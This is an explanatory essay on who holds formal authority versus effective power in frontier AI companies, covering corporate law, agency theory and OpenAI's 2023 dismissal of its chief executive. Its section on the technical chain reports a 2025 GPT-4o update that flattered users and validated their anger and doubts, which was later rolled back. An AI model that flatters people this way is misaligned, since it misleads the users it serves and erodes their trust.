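# Formal corporate authority and effective power inside frontier AI developers

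## Who is supposed to decide in an AI company

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They regularly have to decide whether to train a new model, whether to release it, and whether to change the behavior of a model already in use. Law, corporate charters, contracts and internal policies assign these decisions to particular people or bodies. In practice, other people can sometimes make or block these decisions because they control the chips or the passwords, or because the company cannot do without them.

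A person or body has formal authority when law, a charter, a contract or a written company policy gives them the right to decide. Effective power is the ability to make a decision happen, block it or reverse it, whether or not the rules allow it. A committee with a written right to halt releases has no effective power over a release if it learns of the release a week late. An engineer who can alter a model's instructions from a laptop has effective power over the model's behavior, even if company policy forbids the change.

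### The legal chain

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like many large American companies. Every state has an equivalent of the central provision of Delaware's corporate law, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook.

Shareholders elect the directors and can normally remove them by majority vote, but they have no right to run the business themselves. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law (in the subchapter *Directors and Officers*), the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The board appoints the officers, including the chief executive, directly or by a method set in the bylaws. The officers delegate most decisions to staff.

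Section 141 doesn't require directors to vote on a training run or a release, so they may leave both to the chief executive. When they do decide, section 141(e) protects them if they rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. A board can therefore lawfully approve a release based on a summary by the people who want to release it. Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. If they meet those duties, judges generally defer to their business decisions under the business judgment rule, which the state explains in *The Delaware Way* (Delaware Corporate Law).

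A company's own documents may not specify who decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to Anthropic's board on decisions such as releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. According to the same article, OpenAI's written policy gives the chief executive or a designated alternate the final judgment on whether a model is safe enough to release.

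### What a nonprofit parent, a public benefit charter and investors' contracts change

A nonprofit parent changes who chooses the directors. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, holds 26% of the commercial company's equity but can appoint and remove all of its directors, Stokel-Walker reports. Under section 141(d) of Delaware's corporate law, a charter may let the holders of one class of stock elect their own directors, and under section 141(k) only that class may remove those directors without cause. Whoever holds that class can therefore control the board with a small economic stake. The nonprofit's own directors answer to no shareholders and owe their duties to a charitable purpose.

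Public benefit status changes what directors must consider but does not change the chain of appointment. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. This duty lets directors turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it does not specify how much, and it does not transfer any decision from the chief executive to anyone else.

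Contracts can give an investor or founder a veto without a seat on the board. The limits of such vetoes were disputed for a time. Laster, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held that section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute prevails over common market practice in stockholder agreements. In another Delaware ruling, a company needed its founder's approval before committing to a range of significant transactions. The court thought that such a term could well be valid in a commercial agreement, such as a loan, but not in an agreement about governing the company. Delaware's legislature then amended the statute in 2024 to permit such contracts, so a company can now promise an investor that it will not take certain steps without the investor's consent.

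### Who can go to court

A duty binds only as far as somebody can enforce it. An investor with a contractual veto can sue for breach of contract. Shareholders can sue directors for breaching their duties of loyalty and care, usually on the company's behalf, though the business judgment rule is an obstacle.

The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation is harder to enforce. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they are supposed to balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot sue on this ground. Stockholders can, but section 367 of the Delaware Code requires them to own together at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. In a company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion of stock if it were private but only $2 million if it were listed. Anthropic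 became publicly traded on November 19, 2026, which puts a suit within reach of many more of its stockholders. Winning would still be difficult, because a director meets the standard with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors neglect its purpose, so American states let the attorney general investigate the charity and sue its directors on the public's behalf. Ordinary citizens usually cannot. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general obtained a memorandum of understanding confirming that OpenAI's foundation has the right to choose the company's directors. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought a private $150 billion lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, but a jury ruled against him in May 2026, Fortune reported.

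All of these plaintiffs need to know what happened inside the company. Public benefit corporations must report on their public benefit only once every two years, and only to stockholders unless the charter or bylaws require more. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

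### The technical chain

Even if a board passes a resolution to train a model, someone still has to free up the chips, start the training job and connect the finished model to the product. The people who do this form their own chain of control alongside the legal chain of authority.

Large training runs occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, so the people who allocate the chips also decide which research takes place. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen unnamed sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They said that the team's chips came out of an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter,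 and that executives routinely refused requests for more between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. One source added that nobody had ever defined how to count the 20%, which could have meant an equal share each year or nearly all of it in the fourth. If this account from anonymous current and former insiders is right, a series of budget decisions was enough to make a public commitment fail without anyone having to revoke it.

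Engineers then choose the data and the reward signals for the training run. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The mix of signals shapes the model's manner, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so an engineer who adjusts the mix is deciding something about behavior, even if no executive would recognize it as a decision. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended result of such a choice. Staff had built a reward for a "Nerdy" personality option without realizing that it favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. No one at OpenAI had wanted a model that talked about goblins, but the habit spread even to conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality.

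The company found the cause too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so it added a line to the model's system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation to shape the model's answers without retraining. New text can reach users within minutes, while another round of training commonly takes weeks and a new model takes months. The difference in speed matters for power as well as convenience, because changing a prompt requires production access, which is permission to change the systems that serve users, but no chips or research team.

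Two episodes show how long it can take to reverse a faulty change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The rollout ended on a Friday. Late on Sunday night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A year later Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, and the company released the change on April 16. A wider set of tests then showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. The change was easy to undo, and most of the four days went on discovering the problem. Anthropic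 has since promised broader tests for every change to that prompt and built tools that make such changes easier to review and audit.

### One release, step by step

Breaking a decision into parts makes the two chains easier to compare. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding people's performance). It groups initiation with implementation as "decision management" and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". Its hypothesis is that organizations whose decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences survive by giving management and control to different people. This separation limits agency costs, the losses that arise when one party acts for another whose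 interests differ.

A hypothetical company, a public benefit corporation with a nonprofit parent, wants to put an updated model into its chat app. The head of product has asked for warmer answers. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users look good, but two experienced testers think the new model flatters people.

| Step | Who acts on paper | Who could act in practice |
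|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The head of product proposes the update, and research leads plan the training. | The executive who sets the chip budget can starve the plan. An engineer who adds a reward signal can change what the update is. |
| Ratification | The chief executive approves the release, on the safety team's advice and under powers that the board has delegated. | The staff who write the summary can steer the approval by what they leave out. |
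| Implementation | Release engineers switch users to the new model once they have the approval. | Anyone with production access can switch them, approval or not, unless the software demands a second person's consent. |
| Monitoring | The board and its safety committee review management's reports. | Engineers who watch usage data, and users who complain in public, notice trouble days before a director does. |

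The two testers are not listed in the row for ratification, and OpenAI's real testers were in a similar position in April 2025. Some of them had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. At the time, its tests for dangerous misuse could block a launch, but doubts about the model's personality could not. It then committed to letting such doubts block a launch as well.

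The chief executive's position is also awkward under Fama and Jensen's scheme. When a chief executive rules on a proposal from the head of product, management and control are separate, as they should be. But when the proposal is really the chief executive's own, the same person initiates and ratifies it, and only the board is left to separate the two roles. It can do so if it hears of the release beforehand and has some information that did not come through the chief executive. Economists use the term "real authority" for control that comes from being better informed than the person with the formal right. The scheme should be applied here with caution, because Fama and Jensen were concerned with losses to a company's owners. A bad release may harm people who own nothing in the company, and no competitive pressure of the kind Fama and Jensen describe protects those people.

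### Three tests of power

For any decision about a model, one can ask who could make it happen, who could block it and who could reverse it, both under the company's rules and in practice. In the invented release, only the chief executive was allowed to release the model, but a release engineer was also able to. The board could block the release if it knew in time. The safety team could block it only if the release software requires the team's consent, because its advice alone would not stop the release. Only people with production access could reverse it, and only if the company has kept the old model ready to run.

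*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar but more demanding standard. It defines control as an identifiable person being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and having something to lose by failing to act. It separates technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). It also treats a power to stop the system as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. That seems right as a rule of evidence, though a little harsh on a new committee that has not yet had a reason to act.

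Who can decide can change as a model moves from training to release. Before a training run starts, the executive who controls the chips can block it by refusing to provide them. Halfway through, stopping the run means losing the money already spent on it. After the company releases the model through its own servers, staff can still restore the old one in about a day, as OpenAI did. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, neither the board nor the engineers can retrieve them.

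## Why formal authority and effective power separate

Managers made decisions that belonged to other people long before AI companies existed. In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that nobody could expect the directors of a joint-stock company to guard other people's money as anxiously as partners guard their own. Economists now study this problem under the name agency theory, which examines what happens when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). In an AI company, the board is the agent of the shareholders and the principal of the chief executive, who is in turn the principal of the research staff.

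### Agency costs

An agent who cares about their own career, income or ideas will not always choose what the principal would. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) divides the resulting agency costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on observing and restraining the agent, including through inspections, budget limits, operating rules and pay policies. A board pays a monitoring cost, for example, when it hires outside specialists to test a model before release rather than rely on the research team's own results.

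Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee they will not harm the principal in certain ways, or will compensate the principal if they do. A chief executive might have engineers build the release software so that no model can go out without a second person's approval. This would slow releases but give the board more reason to trust her. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team resembled a weak bond, because the executives had given the team nothing it could keep or claim if the computing power didn't arrive.

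Residual loss is what the principal still loses after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile. Suppose a research lead spends a week of chip time on an experiment that will build her reputation, when the board would have preferred more safety tests. If preventing this would cost more than the week was worth, a sensible board accepts it. Some divergence from the board's wishes is therefore normal even in a well-run company, and an example of it does not prove that its governance has failed.

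Jensen and Meckling believe that agency costs exist at every level of management and in every kind of organization, including universities and governments, but they analyze only top managers and outside investors. They measure the loss by the principal's welfare, which fits poorly with a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

### How the better-informed party comes to decide

Agency costs arise because the agent and the principal want different things. It is less obvious why the agent gets its way when the principal can say no. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this with a model in which a principal and an agent choose one project or none. Here, the principal can be a board and the agent its chief executive.

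At first, all the projects look alike to the board and the chief executive, and at least one is bad enough that neither would pick at random. Each then tries to learn what the projects are worth, and the board succeeds with probability E and the chief executive with probability e. If the board succeeds, it picks the project it likes best. If only the chief executive succeeds, she recommends her own favorite, and the board approves it because it expects her choice to be better for it than a random project or none. The chief executive then has real authority while the board keeps the formal right to decide, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

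The payoffs are:

- Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)
- Chief executive: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

B is the board's profit from its favorite project, and b is the chief executive's private benefit from hers, which can include perks, new skills or a better reputation. The last term in each line is the cost of the effort spent learning about the projects.

The congruence terms, α and β, measure how far the two sides want the same thing. The board can expect α times B when the chief executive's favorite goes ahead, and the chief executive can expect β times b when the board's favorite does. Both terms are above 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, the board loses nothing by letting the chief executive choose. If α is 0.5, it gets on average half of what its own choice would have brought.

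Suppose that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The board decides in 20% of cases and the chief executive in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The board rarely decides, but it can still do well if it has hired a chief executive who wants what it wants (a high α). Before subtracting anything for its own effort, the board can expect 0.56B if α is 0.5 and about 0.85B if α is 0.9.

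A charter that gives the board the last word has little effect if the board seldom knows enough to disagree. If the board instead gave the formal right to the chief executive, with the same values of E and e, the chief executive would decide in 90% of cases, and the board's choice would prevail only in the 2% where it alone was informed. The formal right therefore changes the outcome in only 18% of cases (E × e), those in which both sides know what the projects are worth.

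Two of the model's assumptions fit AI companies poorly. One is that ignorance leads to inaction, whereas a company that fears a competitor may release an AI model that nobody there understands well. The other is that the agent's preferred project is, on average, at least somewhat good for the principal. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects could do real harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve any project until the agent discloses evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works only if the principal can verify the evidence. A safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards they require, can make approval depend on such evidence when the board doesn't understand the AI model itself.

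### When research speeds up

A board's chance of being informed is likely to fall as research accelerates. In one extension of the model, the principal starts investigating only after receiving a proposal, and the product gets closer to obsolescence while she investigates. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves the proposal. In another extension, a principal with more subordinates has less attention for each. A board that meets at fixed intervals while staff prepare more and more releases has both problems.

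In the first three rows below, e stays at 0.9 while the board's E falls. The last row shows a board that monitors much more closely.

| Board informed (E) | Chief executive informed (e) | Board decides | Chief executive decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 50% | 28% | 22% |

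When E falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the chief executive's share of decisions rises from 72% to 85.5%, even though the charter has not changed. The board's formal right makes a difference in only 4.5% of cases, down from 18%.

An agent can also use timing to limit scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose project the principal would dislike might submit it late to leave less time for questions, though a late proposal could itself arouse suspicion. They do not develop this idea formally, but they observe that directors who first see the annual report when it is finished usually have to approve it.

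More monitoring could remedy this, but it also reduces the agent's effort. In the model her effort satisfies (1 − E)b = gₐ′(e), meaning that she works until the burden of a little more effort equals the benefit she expects from it. A board that is often informed often overrules her, so she expects less benefit from finding a good project. The last row of the table assumes that the burden of additional effort rises in proportion to e. If the board raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, e falls from 0.9 to about 0.56, and in 22% of cases nobody finds a worthwhile project. With α at 0.9, the board's expected gain falls from about 0.85B to 0.75B, even before counting the effort of extra monitoring. With α at 0.5, the gain rises from 0.56B to 0.64B. Close monitoring is therefore more useful to a board that has reason to distrust its chief executive.

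This result applies to the search for good ideas, not to the policing of known misconduct. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases like embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. Checking whether an engineer has skipped the required review of a system prompt is like checking for embezzlement. Even in the search for ideas, the public may be no worse off when initiative falls, if that initiative would have gone into training more dangerous models faster.

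Asking the chief executive to keep the board informed may not work, because in the model she gains from making the board's investigation easier only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, β has to be above 0.9, so she will volunteer information only if she would be nearly as happy with the board's choice as with her own. A board that can overrule its chief executive is therefore least likely to hear from her when the two disagree. By contrast, an agent who holds the formal right to decide always gains from a better-informed principal, because the principal cannot overrule her.

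Some boards let management go ahead but keep the power to intervene later, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. If stopping a project would cause a large loss, the principal stops it only when it expects a larger loss from letting it continue. A board may therefore let a costly training run finish even if it regrets the run.

### Control of chips and people

A well-informed board can give a lawful order and still fail because the people it depends on won't cooperate. This model leaves out that possibility, since it treats any board that knows what it wants as able to get it.

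In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that power inside companies comes from access to critical resources, whereas earlier economists had concentrated on ownership. They argue that access can be a better way than ownership to reward people who specialize in the company's work, because it gives them power only if they make the right investment. For example, a researcher with access to a developer's largest cluster and its unreleased models may spend two years learning to work with them. She then has skills that the company needs and finds hard to hire elsewhere, even if she owns none of its shares.

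*The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (Rajan and Zingales, 2001) uses the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi as an example. Institutional investors worried about its direction tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors were within their rights, but much of the agency's value came from the attachment of staff and clients to him, which shareholders could not own.

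An employee's threat to leave is credible only if they have a good alternative. Rajan and Zingales thought easier financing had improved many employees' alternatives, because a team no longer needed its parent company's money to buy equipment. This is only partly true of frontier AI. Well-known researchers may be able to raise money, but they also need thousands of scarce chips, which gives the owners of chips a power over staff that the owners of an advertising agency lacked. A group of researchers is most dangerous to its employer when someone else with enough chips is willing to hire them all.

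Rajan and Zingales advise directors to take an interest in matters they normally leave to managers, such as who reports to whom and who deals with which clients. In an AI company, the equivalent would be deciding who holds production access and whether safety staff can report directly to the board. Rajan and Zingales also recommend paying employees in shares they receive only if they stay. This helps keep staff but gives them a personal interest in the share price. In a company controlled by a nonprofit, the same shares could lead staff to oppose a board that puts safety ahead of the company's value.

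### Being hard to replace

A board's most drastic power is to dismiss the chief executive, but how useful that power is depends on who could replace her. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) model the choice of new directors as a negotiation between the existing directors and the chief executive in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. The more able she seems compared with possible successors, the more bargaining power she has. If the directors badly want to keep her, she can get friendlier directors appointed, who then monitor her less. Kim, Graham and Leary point out in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* that this implies a board's independence may decline over a successful chief executive's tenure.

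Less monitoring may be the right choice if the chief executive really is unusually good, and Kim and colleagues point out that too much monitoring can prevent managers from acting quickly. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of the evidence, reports that boards do seem to change with the chief executive's bargaining power, but that board composition is unrelated to corporate performance. The second finding is less reassuring for an AI developer than for an ordinary company, because a friendly board might be harmless to shareholders and still approve things that endanger other people.

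In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) are more suspicious of managers who have become indispensable. A manager is entrenched when she is protected from removal, either by legal rules, such as the supervoting shares that some founders hold, or because she has become costly to replace. Shleifer and Vishny model the second kind of protection, in which a manager invests the company's money in projects that she can run better than any likely successor and that the company cannot easily sell.

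Suppose a business would be worth $100 million under its current chief executive and $80 million under the best replacement. She spends $60 million expanding it in the direction that suits her, which raises these figures to $150 million and $120 million. The owners are $10 million worse off, since $60 million of spending has bought $50 million of value. But dismissing her would now cost them $30 million instead of $20 million, and replacing her would not recover the $60 million. She can use the larger gap to bargain for higher pay or more freedom. Even if the board realizes that the expansion was a mistake, it may still find that she is the best person to run the expanded business.

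By this logic, ordinary chips do little to entrench a manager, because another manager can use or sell them. Training software that only one person understands does entrench that person, and a supply agreement that rests on the chief executive's friendship with the supplier entrenches the chief executive. Shleifer and Vishny apply their argument to anyone who values their job, including a secretary who invents a filing system that no one else can follow.

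A manager can entrench herself through promises as well as investments. An informal promise of promotion or future pay depends on the manager who made it, whereas a written contract still binds the company after she leaves. Employees who rely on her informal promises may quit when she leaves, so she has a reason not to put them in writing. Shleifer and Vishny's example is Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. They use the same idea to explain why a company's share price sometimes jumps after an executive's sudden death, even though dismissing him would have been a mistake. When he dies, the company probably keeps many of his relationships and stops paying for them, but if he is dismissed, he can take them with him.

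It is hard to prove that a particular manager did any of this on purpose. She may have expanded the business because she liked it or believed in it, and Shleifer and Vishny concede that data could hardly rule that out. Their model also concerns managers who own little of the company, whereas a founder with a large stake bears much of the loss from waste herself. Boards can respond by limiting how much managers may invest, by choosing a chief executive whose ambitions already suit the owners, or by offering generous severance so that she has less reason to make herself indispensable. Her motive hardly matters to the balance of power, though, because a board is in a weak position whenever losing its chief executive would seriously harm the company.

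### When the principal is a mission

All of these theories assume a principal who wants something and can act on it. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. If that mission is treated as the principal, there is no one in that role to read a test report, sell a stake or dismiss anyone. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E is zero, so with e at 0.9 the agent decides in 90% of cases and nothing happens in the other 10%. Whether the agent's decisions serve the mission then depends entirely on α, the agent's sympathy with it.

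Aghion and Tirole show why a large group of principals tends to monitor badly. If n owners share the gain from a project equally, each gets only 1/n of the benefit of investigating and hopes somebody else will do it. When the beneficiary is humanity, the gain is split among eight billion people, so almost nobody has a selfish reason to study a developer's safety tests.

They also describe an exception in which many observers, each noticing a little without effort, may together learn more than one diligent owner would. If 5,000 users each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a fault, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of them will. This helps with faults that users can see, such as flattery in a released model, but not with an unreleased model or a safety test that staff quietly dropped. Users who notice a fault still have no right to overrule the company.

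In practice, other people have to act for the mission. Nonprofit directors, trustees and state attorneys general can do so, but they are agents too, with their own careers and opinions, and the beneficiaries cannot dismiss them if they do it badly.

A deeper objection to using agency theory here is that it presumes an owner whose interests settle what counts as loyalty. Suppose a director thinks the mission requires the company to slow down, while the chief executive thinks it requires a careful company to stay ahead of careless ones. Both may be sincere. A human owner could settle the disagreement by stating her preference, but here a mission takes the owner's place. Until somebody decides what benefiting humanity involves, nobody can put a number on B or α, or tell whether a chief executive who defies the board has betrayed the mission or served it.

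Jensen and Meckling offer only partial help. They say agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even one with no clear principal, such as writing their paper together. So colleagues with different aims have reason to check on each other. But they also define principals as persons and warn against treating a company as an individual with intentions. On their view, "the company's mission" is a phrase that directors, staff and investors use when they bargain with each other.

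According to nonprofit theory, an organization can control its managers without having an owner. The law forbids a nonprofit to distribute its profits to the people who run it, which removes one reason for them to betray its purpose. Fama and Jensen include nonprofits among the organizations that survive by separating decision management from decision control. An outsider can check for that separation without knowing what the mission requires. However, even properly independent directors can approve the wrong decision. The ban on distributing profits also does not stop the staff of a nonprofit's commercial subsidiary from owning shares in the subsidiary.

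Management researchers who favor stewardship theory dispute the assumption that managers are mainly out for themselves. They argue that some managers identify with their organization's purpose and serve it best when their superiors trust them, so heavy monitoring insults them and wastes their time. This fits the model's result that monitoring can backfire when α is high. But a board cannot easily tell a steward from someone who merely sounds like one until money and mission conflict. A real steward may also be harder to restrain than an opportunist, because someone sure she knows what humanity needs has little reason to give way to a board that disagrees.

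The objection seems right about judging whether a decision was good for the mission, but it applies less to judging whether people followed the rules. One can check whether a company ran a promised test, or whether the person named in its policy approved a release, without first deciding what benefits humanity.

### Four predictions

The theories lead to four testable predictions about AI companies. Some of the events that bear on them, such as the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, are well known, and it is easy to fit a theory to a known outcome. A case that contradicts a prediction therefore deserves more weight than one that agrees with it.

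1. Boards and safety committees will overrule management only when they have information that management did not select for them. If they see only management's summaries, they will approve almost everything, and with less scrutiny as releases come faster. The prediction is wrong if such a body blocks a release on the strength of those summaries alone, or if access to independent information makes no difference to how often boards refuse. Refusals alone are a poor measure, because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, people don't propose what they expect their superiors to reject. Proposals that staff changed or withdrew count as well.

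2. If a formal decision angers people whom the company needs, its survival will depend on their outside option. The prediction is wrong if a decision stands even though much of the essential staff could leave on equally good terms and threatens to, or if it collapses when they have nowhere to go. Rules about who may change a model should likewise hold only where technical access matches them. If companies that rely on written rules alone suffer no more unauthorized changes than companies whose software enforces the rules, access matters less than Rajan and Zingales would lead one to expect.

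3. Where a board has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, it will use that power less readily, and give her more say over new directors, the harder she is to replace. Evidence against this would be a board that grew more independent while its chief executive's reputation was rising. So would a successful dismissal of someone on whom the company's staff, investors and chip suppliers all personally depended.

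4. A duty to a mission will change an important decision only if some identifiable person has the information, the legal right and a motive to enforce it. Otherwise the decision will follow the interests of managers, investors or staff. A company that gave up a large amount of revenue for the sake of its mission, with nobody in a position to make it do so and no commercial advantage in prospect, would refute this prediction and support stewardship theory.

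## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday the directors had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had removed him were to leave the board. No court or shareholder had overruled them, and a law firm later found that they had acted within their rights.

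Much of the evidence about those days emerged in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. The witnesses were recalling events more than two years old, and several had reputations or large shareholdings to protect. Their testimony is most useful where it goes against the witness's interest or agrees with a document from the time.

### Six directors and no voting shareholders

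In 2023 the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI, including its commercial business. Outside investors and employees held stakes in a for-profit partnership reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they had all signed an agreement that capped their returns and made the partnership subject to the nonprofit's board and charitable purposes. Neither they nor Microsoft, which invested $13 billion over several years, could vote for directors.

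Three of the board's six members were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Under the bylaws a majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself, as *Non-profit motives* explains.

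Removing Altman therefore took four votes. The three independent directors needed one of the co-founders to join them, and Sutskever was the only plausible candidate. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence from October 2025, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that removal became feasible only after several other directors left in quick succession. The board had the right to dismiss the chief executive throughout, but for most of that year Sutskever did not think he could find the votes.

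### What the directors knew and how they knew it

The board gave one public reason for dismissing Altman. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that Friday, the board said, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work.

According to Fortune (2024), Toner later rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors and said that Altman had made the board's job very difficult for years by withholding information. She has also said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her video testimony, in which she described "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause, involving his honesty, his candor and his resistance to oversight.

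Other directors had similar complaints. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her word alone would count for little, but Toner, who has no such tie, gives much the same account. According to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, McCauley learned of another episode by chance when an employee stopped her after a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for many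 hours without mentioning the breach.

The directors got most of their evidence from two of Altman's executives. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Farrow and Marantz refer to about seventy pages of material, but the exhibit that lawyers showed Sutskever has 52. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which may explain the difference.

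The memo looked weaker under cross-examination. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through the company's Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati, and it "didn't occur" to him to speak to the colleagues whose dealings with Altman he described. He had suggested people for the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had followed up. He now sees secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

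Murati largely stood by the substance of the complaints about Altman. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had undermined her. She also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Altman told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

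This fits the prediction that a board will overrule management only when it has information that management did not select. But the directors got that information because two senior managers had turned against a third, and the board could hardly count on that happening again.

### November 17 to 22

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, November 17, after the four directors voted unanimously to remove him. The board's statement and OpenAI's later review date the removal to that day, but a summary of *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* dates the vote to November 16. Both can be right if the directors voted the evening before they told him. The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay in his job. Brockman resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported, and three senior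 researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, resigned too. Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile".

Sutskever testified that on Saturday, November 18, or possibly on Sunday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, joined a call and expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly called part of this false. According to Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not brought about the call and that she disagreed with his memory of the others' support. She does not dispute that the call took place.

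On Sunday, November 19, Altman came to the office for talks about his return. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, was trying to rehire him, but the talks failed. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming company Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

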